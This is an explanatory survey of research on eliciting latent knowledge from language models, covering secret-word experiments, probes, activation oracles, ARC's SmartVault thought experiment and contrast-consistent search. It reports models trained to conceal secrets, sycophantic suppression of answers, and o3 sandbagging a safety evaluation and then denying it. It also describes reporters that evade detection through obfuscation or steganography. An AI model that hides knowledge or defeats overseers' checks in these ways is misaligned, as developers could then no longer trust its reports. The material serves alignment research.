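# Eliciting latent knowledge from language models: outputs, hidden states and activation oracles

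## What a language model can know without saying it

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of extracting information that a machine-learning model holds but omits from its answers or contradicts in them. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, set out the problem in a 2021 report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the open research group EleutherAI, describes the underlying concern that people have no sure way to find out what a trained system treats as true, so they could not be certain of recovering information that the system has and they lack. The usual approach with a language model is to ask it, but asking may not be enough, for several reasons.

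*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment that shows how what a model knows can differ from what it says. The researchers trained twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, to play a version of the board game Taboo. Each copy had its own secret word, a common English noun such as "smile", and had to give hints about the word without writing it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt or the training conversations, which contained only hints and wrong guesses, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The trained "smile" model gives apt hints, almost never names the word on request and does not confirm it even when a user guesses right. But when the researchers examined the numbers the model computes while producing its hints, they found "smile" in the middle-to-late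 layers as a strong candidate for the next word.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A word like "photoperiodism" may be split into several tokens, starting with "photo". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities.

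Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe this vector as a running total to which every layer adds something. They call the running total the residual stream. For layer 12, leaving out some rescaling, the rule is

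h₁₂ = h₁₁ + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where h₁₁ is the vector after layer 11, a₁₂ is the contribution of the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and m₁₂ is the contribution of a second module (the MLP) that works on one token's vector at a time. In "The capital of France is", attention can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", and an MLP can then add a contribution that makes "Paris" more probable. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation, or hidden state.

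After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix that gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an earlier activation and see which tokens score highest. Cywiński and colleagues used this technique, called the logit lens, to find "smile". It can mislead, because the middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer.

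Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, for a particular purpose. Low-rank adapters reduce the number of values that must be trained. The researcher leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has two matrices of 4,000 by 8, or 64,000 entries. The Taboo models use rank-8 adapters.

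A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict one property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For example, a researcher could build a sentiment probe by collecting activations from film reviews, labeling each review positive or negative, fitting the weights, and testing the probe on new reviews. A common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Two lies and three true statements make six pairs of one lie and one true statement, so a lie detector that scores the lie higher in five of them has an AUROC of about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

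### What "know" means

Claims about what a model knows conflate three properties of information that don't always occur together. Information may be present in an activation, meaning that some procedure, however complex, could recover it. It may be decodable, meaning that a particular reader, such as a linear probe, does recover it. And the model may use it, meaning that its later computation would be different without it. A probe's success shows that information is decodable, but not whether the model uses it.

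A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. As Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it. But a more powerful probe can reach high accuracy by fitting noise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, most of its success comes from its capacity to memorise.

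Even when a probe correctly finds information in a model's activations, the model may not use that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained some models on data in which a linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property reliably, about as well as from models trained on ordinary data. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The philosophical account in *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes carrying information from carrying it in a form that the system can exploit, and treats successful decoding as a test of both. Successful decoding is reasonable evidence that the system could exploit the information, but it does not establish that the system does so.

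To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations, usually by adding a vector, and see whether behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusals in 2024. They averaged the activations from prompts that a model refuses, subtracted the average from prompts that it answers, and found that intervening along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refuses. Behaviour can also give evidence of use. In the follow-up paper *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) asked Taboo models to give hints about any word they liked. The hints pointed to the secret word about as consistently as those of an unmodified model that had the word in its prompt. So these models use their secret, which makes them good test cases, but a given probe may not read the same copy of the information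 that the hints depend on.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge in a way that applies to both outputs and hidden states: a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that some score computed from the model ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones made eight pairs to rank. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly and put "BMW" far ahead of every other answer. Its probability of calling each answer true, when asked, ranked five correctly. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly. What a model knows in this sense always depends on how answers are scored, and a claim about knowledge in the hidden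 states is still a claim about what can be decoded from them.

### Why answers and knowledge come apart

A model that learns to predict human text also learns human mistakes. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative reply, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested answered truthfully on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. These results are for models of 2021, but the mechanism is general, because the most likely continuation of a text need not be true. The results don't show whether the model "knew" better. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) suggests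 that the same model would call the mirror story a superstition if someone asked whether it was true, though the writer had not tried this. Lin and colleagues doubted that anyone could settle such questions systematically with the interpretability tools of the day.

Training can also reward answers that people approve of. After pre-training a model on ordinary text, developers usually fine-tune it on curated answers and then on human preferences between pairs of answers. If the people who compare answers favour the ones that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this tendency, known as sycophancy, to flaws in the preference data. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares successive training stages of three open model families and finds that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and in fine-tuning on curated answers, with preference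 training playing a secondary role. If that is right, models learn much of their approval-seeking by imitating agreeable people.

Sycophancy can hide an answer that the model has already reached. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user responds to a correct answer with only "Are you sure?". They found a set of attention heads, the sub-units of the attention modules, that suppress the original answer and promote a revised one.

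Safety researchers worry most about deliberate concealment, in which a model's behaviour depends on some information that its answers deny or withhold. "Deliberate" need not imply intentions in the human sense. The Taboo models conceal information because their makers trained them to, but concealment can also arise without anyone training for it. Schoen and colleagues, cited by Cywiński and colleagues, report that OpenAI's model o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied having done so.

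Often, though, the model simply fails to retrieve what it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Their probe ranked answers better than any score from the outputs, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts.

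Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reach a related result using only the outputs of stronger models. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in a passage like the one it probably learned from, and as known only if the model answers four questions about it, two of them with the direction reversed. A model might complete the sentence that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when someone asks which band first played there. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% but could not directly recall 25–33%. Generating intermediate reasoning first let them recall 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) offers similar evidence, since further training on a model's own rare correct answers made those answers reliable without adding new facts.

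Calderon and colleagues conclude that when knowledge seems to be detectable only in a model's internals, the right prompt may still bring it out. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment cannot rule this out, because they used only one phrasing of each question.

### Output-based and hidden-state methods

Attempts to close the gap fall into two families, according to the access they need. Output-based methods use only the text that the target model (the model being studied) produces and the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Many of these methods need only an ordinary user account. A researcher can ask the same thing in many ways, sample many answers, or give the model's hints to a second model and have it guess. Others need a little more access, such as the ability to write the opening of the model's reply ("My secret is") and let the model continue, or to see the token probabilities. Cywiński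 and colleagues use the narrower term "black-box" for methods that only supply tokens and sample tokens back. They noted that outside auditors of unreleased models generally had no more access than that in 2025.

Hidden-state methods, such as the logit lens and the linear probe, read the target model's activations, so the researcher needs the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. These methods assume that a model must represent a secret somewhere to act on it, even if training has removed every trace of the secret from its answers. Earlier studies collected in *What do your logits know?* (2026) used hidden states to recover sentence structure, the truth of statements and even the correct answers to questions that a model got wrong.

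Why a model doesn't say what it knows affects which family of methods is likely to help. If the model has failed to retrieve a fact, a better prompt or more reasoning may be enough, because nothing in its training works against the right answer. Output-based methods have more trouble with concealment, because the training that hides the secret acts on the outputs they examine. Even so, one such method, writing the start of the model's reply, worked better than reading its activations in the first comparisons on planted secrets.

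An activation oracle is a hidden-state method that gives its results in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model to take activations as input alongside ordinary text and answer free-form questions about them. The researcher runs the target model on some text, copies one or more of its activations into placeholder positions in a prompt for the oracle, and adds a question. With a Taboo model whose secret word was "tree", they took the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and asked the oracle for the word, and it answered "tree". A linear probe would need new training for each new property, whereas an oracle needs only a new question. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes a drawback of this flexibility in its own account of the method. A target model might have registered several clues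 that a user is Irish without drawing that conclusion. An oracle could learn to draw the conclusion itself, and its answer would then wrongly attribute that belief to the target model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, so it may not even need such clues.

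## Theory: why training on correct answers does not guarantee an honest report

A developer who wants to find out what a model knows could train a second component to answer questions by reading the model's internal state. The developer would train it on questions that people can already answer, hoping that it would then answer questions that they can't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this plan in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem. They concluded that correct answers in training do not guarantee honest answers later, because two very different components could give the same correct answers in training.

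### The vault and the reporter

The report's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many doors, traps and other devices. They are too complicated for a person to coordinate, so an AI system operates them. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences for those whose predicted footage people would rate highly, and carries out the best one it finds.

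Some sequences would get a high rating without protecting the diamond. One might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or put a picture of the room on a screen in front of the camera. The search could find such a sequence without any intent to deceive, because the rating depends only on the footage. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu did not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might defeat them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

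In these cases the predictor has information that the footage lacks. It must take account of the screen to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft. The report does not formally define knowledge, but it lists several signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the fact in question and improves its predictions. This test is stricter than checking whether a probe can decode the fact.

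The reporter answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and shares the predictor's internal computation. To train the reporter, the developers let a weak AI operate the vault. Any tampering is obvious, so people can label the answers with confidence.

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. One variable in the human network might be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for each point in space, with whatever is at that point as its value.

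The direct translator is a reporter that finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and converts them into one of the human locations. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state and infers what a person would conclude from them. If a thief has put a screen in front of the camera and taken the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

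### Why the loss cannot separate them

Suppose that people label 10,000 questions and that the loss, the quantity training tries to reduce, is the share of the reporter's answers that differ from the labels. If every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator both have a loss of zero. If the footage misleads people on 1% of the questions, 100 labels are wrong. The human simulator makes the same 100 mistakes and still has a loss of zero, but the direct translator gives the true answers and has a loss of 0.01, so training favours the human simulator.

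Perfect labels would remove this disadvantage, but they would only produce a tie. The outcome would then depend on which of two equally accurate solutions the training procedure tends to find. Developers can influence this by adding a penalty for some property of the reporter, such as its size, and minimising

J = L + λR

where L is the loss, R is the penalty and λ sets the penalty's weight. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the direct translator (DT) has a lower total than the human simulator (HS) when

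λ(R_HS − R_DT) > ε.

With 1% of labels wrong, a penalty that is 0.03 higher for the human simulator than for the direct translator is large enough, but a difference of 0.005 is too small. If the penalty is higher for the direct translator, the left side of the inequality is negative, and even perfect labels don't help.

For this reason Christiano, Cotra and Xu spend most of the report on penalties and leave labelling errors to an appendix. There they estimate that a reporter needing 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, while one needing a billion examples may require a rate of about one in a billion. To get closer to this, they suggest that developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, train an AI critic to point out the person's possible mistakes, and recheck the few examples that most influence the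 reporter's behaviour in doubtful cases. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had treated labelling errors as a more central obstacle, at least for very powerful systems.

### Harder questions with known answers

Labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows might distinguish an honest reporter from one that imitates a human observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the answers. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. If the operator exploits one and the observer thinks of only three others, the observer will notice nothing, so a reporter that imitates the observer will disagree with the operator's label.

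But training could then produce a better human simulator that checks the footage for all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels, because the operator's plan uses only ideas people can have. It would fail when the AI exploited something outside human knowledge, such as an unfamiliar physical effect that corrupts a memory chip.

AI assistants could extend human knowledge, but training them takes computing power, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that needs only a little more than training the predictor alone. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss, may find useful patterns with less computing power than any process that also has to explain them. In their example, a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does could easily take far more computing power to train than a more powerful successor to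 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A reporter could therefore imitate people who are as well informed as AI assistants can make them within that limit, and still miss what only the predictor has learned.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, ARC similarly suspected that better data would not be enough, and that a solution would probably need a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

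### Penalties and their counterexamples

The report treats research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation has to be coherent, but it need not be likely. One such situation is enough to make the builder look for another method.

One proposal is to penalise complexity, because a direct translator could be simpler than a human simulator. The translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. However, the translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows, and the simulator does not.

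Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they explain what they see in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move across the grid. To report whether an object is present, the translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells. As the patterns get larger, the translator grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. Once the patterns are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler program, and the penalty favours it.

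A penalty on computing time might work better, because the human simulator has to reason from the footage every time, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer could mean consulting a great many of them. The translator might then be slower if the training questions are easy for the human simulator. The penalty might still work if someone can devise questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer by translation.

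Developers could also penalize reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor may establish that a robber has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could answer early. In the breaker's example, a skilled robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still uncertain, so a reporter that answers as soon as it can will say that the diamond is safe.

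### Consistency across many situations

The proposals so far judge the reporter one answer at a time. Developers could also compare its answers across many situations and penalise those that make no sense together.

In an example from Christiano, Cotra and Xu, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and a harmless-looking action, X, can corrupt the camera. After X, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. People don't understand X, so they put both chances at 1%. The footage will show a safe diamond in about 50% of cases, and the direct translator will correctly attribute nearly all of them to tampering. The human simulator infers what happened from the footage, and people would consider the two explanations equally likely. It will therefore report tampering in about 25% of all cases, a successful defence in about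 25%, and almost never both. If the two reported events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). The lack of overlap suggests that the reporter is inferring events from the footage.

A dishonest reporter could learn to remove such patterns before it answers. It would need to know where human expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor many times. But a model twice the size of the human one might find enough of the errors, and running it would take very little compute compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. The report calls the general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". Consistency later became the basis of a method for training probes without labels.

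### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. No proposal received the maximum prize of $50,000, which ARC had offered for a new and sufficiently promising idea. The winning proposals survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC had a new counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

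Some entrants proposed detecting the human simulator by testing whether the reporter can be used to predict human behaviour. A reporter that contains a description of how people reason should be easy to adapt to related tasks, such as predicting how unsure a person will be. Developers could train an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if the auxiliary model succeeds. They could also measure how much they must alter the reporter before it predicts people well.

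ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, a program that gives the same answers as the human simulator but is so scrambled internally that nobody can reuse its parts. Computer scientists widely consider it plausible that a very strong form of such scrambling exists, and weaker forms would defeat these proposals. Scrambling makes the human simulator more complex, but if the original is much simpler than the direct translator, the scrambled version can still be simpler too, so a penalty on complexity would not rule it out.

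The same counterexample applies to penalties on reporters that work with many predictors. These penalties are based on the idea that a direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. In the original report, the breaker responded with a human simulator that checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy to add when the predictor is easy to describe, as a simulation of atoms under a few physical laws would be. Two contest entries therefore proposed to penalise any reporter that developers could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment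 Research Center pointed out that scrambling the reporter would make the conversion hard.

The largest group of prize-winning proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI system. Most of them trained a second model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. True answers should help it, while a human simulator's answers contain nothing about hidden tampering. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second model through its choice of words (steganography). Restricting the reporter to short, fixed answers would prevent this, and consistency checks would limit its freedom to invent facts. ARC replied that footage always leaves some facts undetermined, so a reporter could still encode information in its choice among the stories that fit the footage. Whether anyone has tampered with the camera is one of those undetermined facts, so the reporter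 might give whichever answer the code requires.

Another proposal was to start with a very simple predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and to update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center links this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because dishonesty would take a larger change. It objects that the predictor may acquire a completely new way of making predictions. The honest reporter would then need a whole new translation, even while the new method had only a small effect on the predictions. Adding a human simulator for that part could take a smaller change, which would make the reporter honest about some of what the predictor knows and unreliable about the rest.

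### When concepts do not line up

All of ARC's counterexamples depend on a difference between the predictor's concepts and ours, which ARC calls an ontology mismatch. When ARC announced the report, it described mapping between the two as the core difficulty. For example, the predictor might represent the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried more about a messier case, in which parts of the predictor's computation are useful but correspond to nothing people would recognise as a concept. They thought this possible for large language models. It would then be hard to tell whether a model's words describe its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

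The direct translator therefore rests on the assumption that some functions can turn the predictor's variables into human ones. The report concedes that there is no precise way to specify these functions and no proof that they exist. The informal idea is that both networks make good predictions because they correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to translate between them through that reality.

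For some questions this leaves more than one defensible answer. Suppose people believe "miasma", or bad air, causes influenza, while the predictor represents viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. "No" is literally true, but "yes" identifies the real cause of the pattern that people use the word to explain. Christiano, Cotra and Xu lean towards "yes", though they regard the choice as a philosophical question and would not count either answer as a failure. If a poisoner had made the guests ill, "yes" would be a bad answer under either reading, because the virus that usually causes the pattern was absent.

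The report therefore limits its aim to what it calls narrow elicitation, in which the reporter only has to avoid clearly wrong answers to questions whose meaning is clear. For example, if someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it is wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. The questions about the vault suit this limit well because they concern physical events. Questions about what an AI system is trying to do, or whether it is lying, are less clear, and the report deliberately avoids them. People auditing a language model may have to ask them anyway.

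### Objections to the worst-case method

A counterexample of this kind shows that a training method could fail, but not how often it will. ARC itself said that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The predictor has already computed what is happening, so reading off its conclusions may well be the easiest solution for training to find. The report treats this optimistic view as a real possibility.

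Christiano, Cotra and Xu give two reasons for working on the worst case anyway. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after they become able to, with little warning and no time to develop another. Testing an idea on paper is also much quicker than building and training a system. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

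Their practical advice is less demanding. Developers should train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will probably give the answer a person would give, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only a minority of reporters raise it. This works only if at least one reporter detects the problem and training doesn't reward reporters for raising alarms.

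Another criticism is that the human simulator is only one example of a reporter that reasons for itself instead of reading the predictor's conclusions. Such a reporter need not aim to please people, though the name suggests that it does. It could use concepts that no human has, make no attempt to imitate anyone, and still fit all the training labels by working out the answers from the footage. On questions beyond its ability, it would be wrong because it could not work out the answer, however good its "intentions". On this account, a reporter is bad if its answers don't come from the predictor's conclusions, so a test for flattery would miss many bad reporters.

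The criticism broadens the problem but does not remove it. The Alignment Research Center later partly addressed the criticism by explaining that "human simulator" also covers imitations of people who have had a great deal of help from AI. Such imitations may be far more capable than any person. The same question arises for an activation oracle, which is itself a capable language model.

Another objection comes from logic and applies even to a reporter that never reasons about the footage. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each term in a set of sentences, and the same sentences can be true under many interpretations. If we treat people's answers during training as the sentences, training rewards any mapping from words such as "diamond" and "camera" to parts of the predictor's state that makes those answers true. The intended mapping links "diamond" to whatever represents diamonds,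 but another might link it to the representation of something else that was present in the same training examples. If people give a wrong answer, training rewards a mapping that makes that answer true more than the intended one.

More examples will eliminate many accidental mappings, and a preference for simple mappings will eliminate more. But the larger the predictor is compared with the set of answers, the more alternatives remain, and the predictor gives no signal when a mapping misreads it. Reporting what the predictor represents as true also differs from reporting what is true about the vault, because a faithful reporter would repeat the predictor's mistakes rather than correct them. Accuracy about the world is therefore an imperfect measure of success if the purpose is to find out what a model represents as true.

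One possible remedy is to train the reporter on the findings of researchers who study the predictor's internal mechanisms. The labels would describe what a particular part of the network represents, and training would reward the reporter for attending to the network's structure. Researchers could also follow each concept from the point in training where it first appears, while the network is still simple enough to understand. The remedy depends on the researchers interpreting the network correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu expect the hardest cases to be those where a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and in those cases researchers can easily find a structure that isn't really there. Researchers who interpret a network by hand also need a way to choose between rival interpretations, and a rule that did this reliably could serve as the missing penalty.

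### From reporters to reasons

The approach that most interested ARC at the end of 2021 was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. Suppose the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts, with a strong connection between them. A direct translator's answers will then agree because of that connection. The human simulator's answers will agree because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If developers could identify the reason in each case, they could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano, Cotra and Xu acknowledged that they could not yet define "reason" precisely.

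From late 2022, ARC pursued this question by studying heuristic arguments, which are explanations of a network's behaviour that fall short of formal proof. It also proposed using them for mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. In the vault example, a detector would learn the usual explanation for footage of a safe diamond and raise an alarm when that explanation no longer held. It would not need a reporter to translate the predictor's knowledge into words, but people would still have to find out what had gone wrong.

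## Experiments with probes trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues made the first empirical attempt at the problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a year after the Alignment Research Center's report. They set aside the worst case and asked whether they could make progress with the language models of the day. They trained a probe without labels, because a reporter that learns from human labels may also learn people's mistakes. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and expected few other features inside a language model to have the same structure.

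### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. Researchers write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the model on both versions of this contrast pair and record the activation at the last token, without using the model's own answer.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose that, for two questions, one number in the activation is 11 and 9 in the "Yes" versions, and 1 and 3 in the "No" versions. The averages are 10 and 2, so subtraction leaves 1 and −1 for "Yes", and −1 and 1 for "No". This removes the large gap between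 the groups and leaves only the differences between questions.

A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers read as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only when at least one probability is close to 0. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If a probe answers 0.5 to both versions, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25. Without the first term, a probe could get a loss of 0 by answering 0 to everything.

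To predict an answer, the researchers average p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and they read anything above 0.5 as "yes". In the example the average is 0.85, so the prediction is "yes". But the loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes". A probe that separates true from false perfectly has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that gives the opposite answer every time. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

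They also described how to determine, at least in principle, which side of the probe means "true" and which means "false" without using labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The joined statement should then fall on the false side, provided the model can handle such combinations.

### Results on six models

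Burns and colleagues tested six models, including Google's T5, the question-answering model UnifiedQA, and GPT-J, an open model that generates text one token at a time. The ten datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from almost every dataset, trained on 60% of them, and used about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

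"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer the model gives the higher probability, after adjusting the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time. Calibrated zero-shot was right 67.2% of the time on average, and CCS 71.2%. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Much of the four-point gain came from T5, where CCS did 12.7 points better. CCS did 5.7 points better on GPT-J, about two points better on two other models and about two points worse on RoBERTa. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

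Other tests suggested that CCS did more than detect the answer the model was about to give. The researchers used a DeBERTa model trained only to fill in missing words and put the label in the middle of the text, so the output at the last token should contain little information about it. CCS still classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, against 71.6% for a method based on the outputs. Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

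The experiment most relevant to latent knowledge used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before the real question, stating for example that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. These prompts had little effect on most of the models, but they lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

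This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The misleading prefix may therefore have confused the model without prompting it to imitate falsehoods. The robustness also held only in the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. In the decoder, which writes the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The researchers did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

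### What else satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that does not use consistency. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, only about one point less than CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy may therefore come from building contrast pairs and finding whatever stands out in them, rather than from the consistency loss.

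Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish a probe that detects knowledge from one that detects any other yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with an odd number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. With 600 training questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and all of them give zero loss.

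Their second proof extends this to probes that give intermediate probabilities. They take any probe and reverse its answers on any chosen questions by replacing each probability p with 1 − p. This leaves the loss unchanged, provided they correct the original formula, which counts values near 0 as confident but not values near 1. Under the original formula, reversing the pair 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. Under the corrected formula, both pairs have a loss of 0.02.

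The proofs show which classifiers the loss allows, but they don't establish which one training will find. A linear probe can express only some of these classifiers on real activations, and training is more likely to find some than others. The feature the probe learns could depend on the prompt, the model or the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues saw no theoretical reason why it should be knowledge.

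More logical rules would help only up to a point. Take two unrelated statements, A and B, and a third, "A and B". There are eight ways to label the three as true or false. Logic rules out four of them, including any that label A false and "A and B" true, but it does not determine which of the other four is right. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues more generally that even all the axioms of probability cannot separate truth from properties such as "true and commonly believed". A person can also hold consistent beliefs that are false, so the human simulator could pass any consistency test that the person it imitates would pass.

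Levinstein and Herrmann add that the probe's outputs should not be taken as the model's degrees of confidence. If a model is 60% sure of a statement and 40% sure of its negation, a probe that outputs those numbers has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 99% and 1% has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty however confident the model is.

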